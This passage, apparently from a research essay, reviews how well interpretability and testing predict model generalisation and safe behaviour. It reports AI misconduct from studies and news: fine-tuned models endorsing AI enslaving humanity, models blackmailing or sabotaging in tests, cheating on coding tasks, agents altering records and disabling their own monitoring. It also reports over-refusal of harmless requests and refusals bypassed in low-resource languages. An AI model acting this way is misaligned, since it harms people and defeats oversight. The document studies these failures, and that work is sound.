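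For each class, such as "dog", they extracted a circuit in each training style. A model should generalise well if its dog circuit is similar in photographs and cartoons but different from its horse circuit. Their circuit alignment score is

*CAS = (average similarity of same-class circuits) − (average similarity of different-class circuits)*

If these averages are 0.8 and 0.3, for example, the score is 0.5.

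The models' ranking by circuit alignment had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on the new style. The correlation was 0.73 for ordinary accuracy on held-out images in the familiar styles, and 0.72 for a method that measures how often models agree with one another, although that method also used unlabelled images in the new style. On two larger datasets, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.79 for circuit alignment, and 0.68 and 0.62 for ordinary accuracy.

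Circuit alignment directly outperformed a behavioural test, but its practical value was modest. To find the best model for cartoons, a developer would have had to try the top five models ranked by circuit alignment, compared with the top seven ranked by ordinary accuracy. The method also needs several training styles. With only one, its correlation with accuracy was between 0.39 and 0.52. It therefore measures whether a model's circuits stayed similar across the styles the developer already had, and a fairer behavioural test would measure how well accuracy held up across those same styles.

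Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of styles grows, but their proof assumes the point in dispute, that models which generalise better always have higher scores. They support this assumption theoretically only in the extreme case, by proving that a model with perfect accuracy on every style must have circuits that persist across styles and stay distinct between classes. For less accurate models, they rely on experiments. They recommend using the score alongside ordinary validation, and warn that a high score doesn't show that any particular answer is correct.

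*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits in vision transformers to choose a model before deployment and to monitor it afterwards. Its two measures tracked performance on changed images better than existing measures did, by an average of 13.4% and 34.1%. These included medical images from other hospitals and photographs from other locations. In the comparison by Banerjee and colleagues, the monitoring measure reached a correlation of 0.98 on the four styles, but it needs images of the new kind and examples of earlier changes for calibration.

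### Predicting failures before running the input

A forecast is more useful if it comes before the model has seen the input. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong from its activations on the separate parts. They expect errors where superposition makes the directions for two concepts overlap, as it did for neighbouring intersections in the taxi network. For *n* directions, they measure this interference as

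*I = maxᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ |cos θᵢⱼ|*

where *θᵢⱼ* is the angle between directions *i* and *j*, and the sum leaves out *i* itself. Two directions at right angles have an interference of 0, and two directions 60° apart have 0.25.

One test used questions such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" The researchers recorded the model's activations on "author of *1984*" and on "birth year of George Orwell", and kept only cases where it answered both parts correctly. They then grouped the combined questions by interference. In Llama-3.2-3B, groups with more interference tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.855, and the pattern was similar in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The relation is probably weaker for single questions, because grouping averages out much of the variation.

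The method also worked for small transformers trained on SCAN commands and for facts in other languages. To estimate whether a model would answer a question correctly in Spanish, for example, the researchers compared the direction for the fact asked in English with the main directions for Spanish text, so they didn't need to translate the question. On Llama-3.2-3B, these estimates beat the base rate in every language. On Qwen2.5-14B, they failed for Chinese, perhaps because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese and doesn't have to combine an English fact with a language.

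These forecasts still depend partly on tests, because Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the combined questions to choose which layer to measure. They also compared their language-model forecasts only with the overall failure rate, and not with a stronger forecast based on behaviour, such as one that uses the model's confidence about each part. The results show that the angles contain information about failures, but not that they contain more than a good tester could get from the model's outputs.

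A circuit can score well at predicting a model's errors without being a better guide than running the model. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a small circuit served as a compact summary of a language model, and its preference between possible answers ranked the model's errors with a median score of 0.894. The whole model's preference would have scored 1, because the study used that preference to define the errors.

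### Why a mechanism may not carry over

A mechanism that researchers find on some inputs may not operate on others. Counterfactual simulation checks whether the mechanism operates on each new input, but it flags an answer as suspect whenever the usual mechanism does not. Some of those answers may be correct, since networks often have several circuits that can do the same task. The search for the variable can also go wrong, as Kumon and Yanaka found with new words and a new sentence template.

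A search with enough freedom can find an algorithm that isn't in the network. Researchers using causal abstraction map a network's states to an algorithm's variables and test the match by swapping states between inputs. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm matches almost any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the set of inputs is countable, that different inputs always produce different states in every layer, that every layer has some state leading to each possible answer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

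Roughly, each state then identifies its input. A complicated mapping can therefore calculate what the algorithm would output and select a state that makes the network produce that output, without the network doing the calculation itself.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find such mappings. The task was to name the person who receives something, and the algorithm tracked the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, every swap gave the predicted result, even in untrained Pythia models with random parameters. They measured this on held-out examples, so a standard held-out test would not have revealed the problem. When they restricted the mappings to linear ones that rotate or reflect the axes, the match became nearly perfect only as the model learned the task.

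Restricting the search to linear mappings therefore helps, but networks may store some variables non-linearly, and nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow. Geiger and colleagues suggest using generalisation and prediction to approach this question. A mapping that did the calculation itself would not obviously distinguish right from wrong answers after a change of currency. The linear mappings that Huang and colleagues used did distinguish them, which is some evidence that these mappings had found variables the model uses. Repeating the experiment with more flexible mappings would show whether successful prediction can separate real mechanisms from invented ones.

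Findings may also fail to carry over from one model to another. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare models without first working out their algorithms. They alter parts of a model that don't affect the task, then check whether the altered version's activations are closer to the original's than to another model's. If the activations are about equally close to both, the two models probably share a method and get a score near 1.

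On the task of naming the recipient, the average similarity score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. Researchers may therefore be able to learn how a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters does this task by studying one with 160 million, but may not be able to by studying GPT-2. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

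A part found in one model may also exist in another, but in a different place. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked attention heads that attend to the preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine training runs of each. The heads appeared at about the same time in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied more. A researcher can expect to find such a head in a new run but still has to search for it. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't show that they do the same job in each model.

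### What a proof would add

A proof about a model can cover inputs that nobody has run it on. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They ran the models on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs and found an average accuracy of 99.92%. Testing every input is already a proof of accuracy, but each number added to the input makes that proof at least 64 times longer.

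The researchers shortened the proof by using the networks' mechanism. The single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so for the input 50, 49, 49, 49 the head gives about 53% of its attention to 50, while for 50, 40, 40, 40 it gives nearly all of it. Because the networks' parts combine in a simple way, the researchers could show that they only needed to examine sequences with at most three different numbers and assume the least favourable order. Other proofs use more of the mechanism and examine even fewer cases.

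| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | At least 99.92% |
| Examine sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | At least 95.31% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | At least 70.2% |

With ten numbers instead of four, testing every input would mean running about 10¹⁸ sequences, while the main term in the amount of computation the second proof needs would grow only about sixfold.

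Such a proof has an advantage over an ordinary explanation, because a mistaken account of the mechanism can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. The proof assumes that every part the account leaves unexplained does as much harm as possible. This worst-case assumption is also the main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger networks. The small unexplained effects may cancel out in practice, but the proof has to assume that they all make the result worse, and the allowances for them grow from one part of the network to the next until the guarantee is worthless.

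The guarantees also concern average accuracy over a stated set of inputs. A guarantee of 95.31% allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and it would not protect someone who used only the inputs the network gets wrong. If the mix of inputs changed, the researchers would need a new calculation for the inputs that had become common.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extends the method to networks that learn operations such as combining two rearrangements of four objects. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the proved accuracy was close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes these proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation gives a stronger guarantee from a shorter proof. The proofs still cover only networks that were each trained for a single mathematical task.

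### How far these methods reach

None of these studies tests a current frontier model. The largest model Lu and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues ran counterfactual simulation on models with 8 and 13 billion parameters, but not on one with 70 billion because it needed too much computing power. The method runs the model once for every swap, which takes a lot of computation when an answer is long.

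Counterfactual simulation needs computing power, access to a model's activations and an algorithm to check against. The leading laboratories have the first two for their own models, so the lack of an algorithm may be the greater difficulty. Researchers have an algorithm for comparing a price with two limits, but nobody has one for a software task that takes a skilled person a day. A partial account can still help. Huang and colleagues knew how a model selects an option in a multiple-choice question, but not how it solves problems in law or algebra. When they added a misleading option, they still predicted the model's mistakes slightly better than its confidence did. The nearest use in a frontier model is therefore probably to check one narrow variable, such as whether the model has decided to refuse, rather than to forecast whether a long piece of work will be correct.

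Outsiders without access to a model's parameters or activations can only test its outputs, or study an open model and hope that the findings also apply to the closed one.

### An experiment that would decide

Huang and colleagues both designed the predictor and selected the changes, knowing that the changes reduced accuracy. A stronger experiment would separate these roles. One team would get the model's parameters and activations, while a second team with the same budget would get only its outputs but could run any tests it liked. Once both teams had fixed their methods, a third group would choose the new inputs, including some changes it expected to be harmless. Each team would then register a probability that the model would answer each input correctly.

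They should make two forecasts, one before anyone runs the model on the new inputs and one after the model has answered but before anyone marks the answers. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs the first kind, and a monitor needs the second.

The judges could score both with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast *p* and the result *o*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

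*B = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²*

A lower score is better. Suppose the model gets 80% of the new inputs right. A team that forecasts a 90% chance of a right answer on every input scores 0.17. A team that forecasts 95% for the inputs the model gets right and 40% for the others scores 0.034. A team therefore scores better if it can predict which inputs the model will get wrong, as well as how many.

The experiment would need dozens of changes and several models, since a thousand questions with the same new currency symbol test only one change. It should also include a forecast that combines both teams' information. If adding the internal evidence did not improve on the behavioural forecast, developers would do better to put their effort into more tests. If it helped mainly on changes unlike anything the second team had tried, the critics of testing would be right about the cases that matter most to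 them. If it helped only on familiar kinds of change, looking inside would be a more efficient way to test, but it would not give developers a reason to trust a model on a new kind of input.

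## What this means for predicting safe behaviour

To score a contest between forecasters, judges have to mark each of the model's answers right or wrong. This is easy for sums and subject-verb agreement, but harder for safe behaviour, because a model can apply one procedure consistently to every new input and still do harm if the procedure leads to something its developers didn't intend. Anyone predicting safe behaviour therefore has to ask both how general a mechanism is and whether it tends to produce the right result.

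| | Intended aim | Unintended aim |
|---|---|---|
| General | Models refused 87.9% of harmful requests across ten widely used languages | An agent kept its skill on new game levels but not its goal of collecting coins; a model trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers on other subjects |
| Narrow | After safety training, a model refused harmless requests worded like harmful ones | After training on bad medical advice, a model got worse mainly at medicine |

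These placements are matters of degree and depend on the range of inputs. Refusal that generalises across ten languages may not extend to an eleventh.

### Refusal in different languages

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and much of that training is in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues translated 572 harmful requests into 13 other languages and gave them to three models (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, 2025). Gemma-2-9B complied with 0.4% of the requests in English and at most 7.9% in 12 of the other languages. In the thirteenth, which has far less training text, it complied with 56.6%, and the other two models complied with 74.0% and 82.9%.

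To see how the models represent harmful requests, Wang and colleagues subtracted the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. The resulting directions were nearly parallel across languages, which suggests that the models use much the same refusal mechanism in each. However, the activations for harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated outside English. The researchers concluded that the models often fail to recognise harm in other languages.

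Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, dispute this. They tested three models in 23 languages, grouped by how much text each language has on the web. Average refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in the top group to 78.9% in the middle one and 43.9% in the bottom one. The researchers then gave each request a harmfulness score

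*s = h · v*

where *h* is the model's activations and *v* is the direction from harmless to harmful requests, learned from the top group. In most languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one over 85% of the time, even in some where the model rarely refused. But the scores were lower overall in the bottom group.

Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5 on its internal signal of harmfulness. If harmful requests in English score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, the model refuses the harmful ones and answers the rest. If the scores in another language are about 4 and 1, a probe can still tell the requests apart, but the model answers both. The model would have a mechanism for recognising harm but fail to recruit it to control refusal. Aziz and colleagues tested a repair that used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language to reset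 the threshold, then strengthened or weakened the signal based on the new threshold. The gap between refusal of harmful and of harmless requests grew from about 34 points to 54.5. Some harmful requests were still answered after the researchers strengthened the signal, so the threshold does not explain every failure.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) supports the more pessimistic view, reporting that requests in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the model's English representation of safety. The two findings are compatible, because a weak signal can still be readable. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that languages sharing more internal pathways with well-resourced ones were safer, and *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training transfers better between related languages, such as Polish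 and Czech. An English test therefore predicts safety better in some languages than in others, and measuring shared pathways may help to predict which.

### Refusal that depends on wording or on the start of a reply

A model can also learn to refuse because of features that merely accompany harmful requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took harmful training requests and removed only the harmful part. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it "legally and securely". They then gave safety training to a version of Llama 3 that otherwise seldom refused anything.

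The model refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites before this training and all of them after training on harmful requests alone. When the researchers also included ordinary harmless requests in the training, it refused 71.4%. That fell to 45.4% when the researchers reworded the rewrites to keep only the general idea, so refusal depended partly on how closely the wording matched the training examples.

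That mixed training also made the model refuse 95.8% of grade-school maths problems in a test set. It complied with only 1.4% of the requests in one harmful-request benchmark, so a tester using that benchmark alone would have called it very safe. Replacing about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples with 248 based on the rewrites cut refusal of the maths problems to 1.0%, but compliance with the harmful requests rose to 8.0%. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so these figures don't show how useful or harmful the other replies were.

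Single words can have a similar effect. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added an alarming but irrelevant word to harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B had refused less than 1% of the time. This raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than adding a neutral word did. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the word as part of the request, so it may have misread the request rather than just reacted to the word. In all eight models tested, alarming words shifted the activations along a shared direction. The size of the shift helped predict how much refusal would rise, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.77.

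Refusal can be narrow in another way, if safety training changes mainly the beginning of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measured this by comparing a model's predictions before and after safety training at each position in the reply:

*D = Σ p(t) ln [p(t) / q(t)]*

Here *p(t)* is the probability of token *t* after training and *q(t)* is its probability before. If training raises the probability that a reply starts with "Sorry" from 1% to 99%, and we group all other tokens together, *D* is about 4.5 at that position. *D* is 0 at any later position where the predictions are unchanged. The paper found that the differences were largely concentrated in the first few tokens. A model with this pattern can do well on standard safety tests, because its replies to harmful requests normally start with a refusal.

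*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models continue to represent whether a reply is safe while they write it, so this information may last longer than its effect on the output. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training as typically shallow, but reports a training method that moves most of the change to an assessment the model writes before deciding how to reply. Shallowness therefore results from common training methods and is not a fixed property of language models.

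### When skill carries over but the goal does not

A model whose refusals depend on wording has the intended aim but pursues it unreliably. Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which a system competently pursues an aim other than the intended one. The standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is an agent that learned to play a video game by trial and error. It got a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often passing the coin on the way.

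"Get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward on every training level, just as "plus" and "quus" agree on every past sum. More levels of the same kind would not have distinguished them. The agent's skill at avoiding obstacles was general, so testing that skill would not have shown that the agent might pursue the wrong goal on new levels.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the failure more strictly. The system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. An agent that falls into a pit doesn't meet this definition, because it has lost its skill. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that researchers often can't tell the two failures apart, and can't yet show conclusively that a system has learned a goal that only coincided with the intended one. The coin agent, for instance,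 may have learned "move right" without representing any destination.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that predicts the results of its actions and picks the action whose predicted results score best on a biased measure. Improving its predictions makes it better at achieving the wrong result. More varied training could fix the coin agent, but only if it included coins in other places.

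Earlier training also affects which aim a model learns from its examples. Anthropic taught each model one of two written specifications of values, then trained the models on identical examples of preferences about cheese. When asked about other subjects, such as art and transport, each model expressed preferences that fitted the specification it had been taught. A developer could not have predicted from the cheese examples alone which values a model would generalise.

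### When narrow training spreads

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The trained model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia. It also gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

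*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the request presented it as educational. Two models could therefore learn to write the same flawed code but answer other requests differently, depending on the code's apparent purpose in training.

One explanation is that training strengthens a character the model already represents. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies an internal feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Of the features tested, this one most effectively pushed the original model towards misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 17% to 35% across several models and kinds of training data. In every model, training strengthened features for sarcasm,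 manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal and empathetic language. But most of the features that changed were not obviously related to safety.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They argue that bad behaviour spreads mainly to prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data. They measured the distance of a prompt *x* from that data as

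*d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), c)*

where *h(x)* is the original model's activations on the prompt and *c* is the average for the training prompts. The distance is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

The researchers used 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully, and had another model score the answers for evil from 0 to 100. Over 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before the harmful training. They could therefore use the activations of a model that had not yet received the harmful training to predict roughly where the harm would spread. They calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, in the layer where it was strongest, so forecasts for single prompts would be less accurate. For three of the four training sets, nearby prompts also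 tended to leave more freedom in how to answer, which may explain part of the correlation.

The same study tested whether misalignment has a single internal direction. In one model, training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice produced similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.77. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. A monitor built around one known case of misalignment could therefore miss another.

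These results don't rule out every version of the persona account, since different data might bring out different characters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also describes two explanations that need no persona. In one, training on some features also affects nearby features in superposition. In the other, the model becomes more likely to follow instructions and to interpret them as having hostile intent.

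The effects of harmful training do not always spread so far. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two OpenAI models to give bad medical advice. One had already undergone reinforcement learning that included rewards for good conduct, such as honesty and caution about risk, while the other had undergone no reinforcement learning. The table shows how far their scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

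| Evaluation | Without earlier training | With earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models got much worse at medicine, but the damage spread much less in the model that had earlier been trained with rewards for good conduct. Those rewards may not be the cause, because any kind of reinforcement learning might have had this effect. Either way, the harmful examples alone did not determine how far the harm spread.

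### The case that good conduct can become general

If bad conduct can spread from a narrow set of examples, perhaps good conduct can too. Jagadeesh and colleagues provide the best evidence. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in 12 subject areas and rewarded good conduct in them. A comparison model had the same amount of training without the replacement. The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

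In a stricter test, all the conversations about good conduct concerned health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects. One of these gave the model coding tasks it could not solve honestly, and its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This improvement did not come from medical facts or from examples of code in the new data.

The researchers checked several other explanations for the improvement. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, so the conversations alone were not enough. The model refused more often, in 2.7% of everyday chats instead of 1.5% and in 23.9% of alignment tests instead of 13.2%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered. It also improved on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real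 user data, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points, so recognising artificial tests does not fully explain the improvement.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that the kind of training data affects how widely good conduct generalises. The tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

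The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These conversations were much less like the tests, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The model trained on these conversations also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on plain examples close to the tests had improved the test scores without improving results on other audits, which makes the tests less useful for finding misconduct.

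Both studies suggest that training can make good conduct more general, so we shouldn't assume that safety is always a collection of shortcuts. But a score of 0.400 for not cheating still leaves many failures. Companies also ran both studies on their own models. Neither study identified a mechanism for good conduct, so we can't use them to predict where that conduct will fail. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes agents altering records and hiding a code change in simulated workplaces, after models had improved on the original blackmail tests.

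### Why safe behaviour is harder to predict than sums

Every sum has one right answer, but reasonable people disagree about whether a model should answer some medical or legal questions. Instructions can also be unclear about what a model may do. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission they had not been given, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

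Even when people agree on the standard, measuring it is difficult. In Li and colleagues' study, human scores for how evil an answer was correlated at only about 0.6 with the automated judge's. Aziz and colleagues' refusal judge matched human judgments on 92.5% of a sample, which is good enough to compare 87.9% with 43.9%. But a judge that is wrong on 7.5% of a million replies makes 75,000 mistakes, and 100 real failures would be hard to find among them.

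Some people also search for inputs that make a model fail. If each attempt has an independent 0.01% chance of succeeding, 10,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their chances may be better. The failure rate for ordinary users is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave with a determined attacker.

For safety, rare failures can also matter more than average performance. A model that is safe on 99.99% of a million requests fails 100 times. A hundred arithmetic errors may matter little, but a single failure that helps someone cause serious harm could outweigh all the successes.

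The average also depends on the mix of requests. If requests of kind *g* make up a share *w* of the total and the model fails on a share *f* of them, the overall failure rate is

*F = Σ w_g f_g*

Suppose all 100 failures come from one kind of request that occurs 1,000 times in the million. The model then fails on 10% of those requests. If a new group of users sends 200,000 of them in the next million, it fails 20,000 times, although the model hasn't changed. Failures can be concentrated in practice too. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B equal numbers of harmful requests in 14 languages, one language accounted for about 59% of its failures.

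Random tests can easily miss a weakness concentrated in a rare kind of request. A tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.01%, by the same calculation that gave 3,000 tests for a rate of 0.1%. A kind of request that makes up one in 10,000 would appear in that sample about three times. If the model fails on 10% of such requests, it has a 73% chance of passing all three.

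### What would justify trust for a stated range of uses

"This model is safe" is too broad a claim to justify. A clinic might instead ask whether a model without access to patient records or the internet will safely answer staff questions about drug interactions in English and Spanish. The developer can then list the kinds of request this covers, including ambiguous ones, and experts can agree in advance what counts as a safe answer to each.

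The developer should report a failure rate for each kind of request instead of one average. With 20 kinds, the developer would need about 6,000 tests of each kind without a failure, or 120,000 in all, to show with 95% confidence that all 20 rates are below 0.1%. The tests should include harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. People who did not train the model should write some of the tests, and the developer should not train on anything similar.

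To test which aim a model has learned, we need cases where the intended aim and a plausible substitute lead to different answers, as moving the coin did for the game agent. A medical model might have learned to agree with the person asking, which gives the right answer whenever that person is right. Questions in which a senior doctor confidently proposes a dangerous dose would distinguish a model that agrees from one that answers correctly.

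Evidence from inside the model could then support extending trust from tested requests to untested ones. Queloz and Beckmann point out that tracing a single answer justifies trust only for that type of task in that type of case. For the clinic, researchers would need to find the internal signal for a dangerous interaction, then show that it responds to the drugs and doses whatever the wording or language, and that changing it changes the advice. Huang and colleagues' method for checking key variables could then flag answers in which this signal is unclear. If the signal were strong in English and weak in Spanish, the clinic should trust the model only in English, even if it had passed the Spanish tests so far.

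An independent team should also search for failures and report the worst it finds and how much effort the search took. A chatbot that only a clinic's staff can use faces fewer attackers than a public one, so the same model could be acceptable in the clinic but not for public use. The model should be tested again after any further training, on subjects both inside and outside the training data, because training on a narrow set of examples can change its behaviour on other subjects.

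When an agent can run programs and act on the public's instructions, no one can list in advance every kind of request it will get. Trust in such an agent would therefore have to depend partly on limits outside the model, such as which files it can change and which actions need a person's approval.
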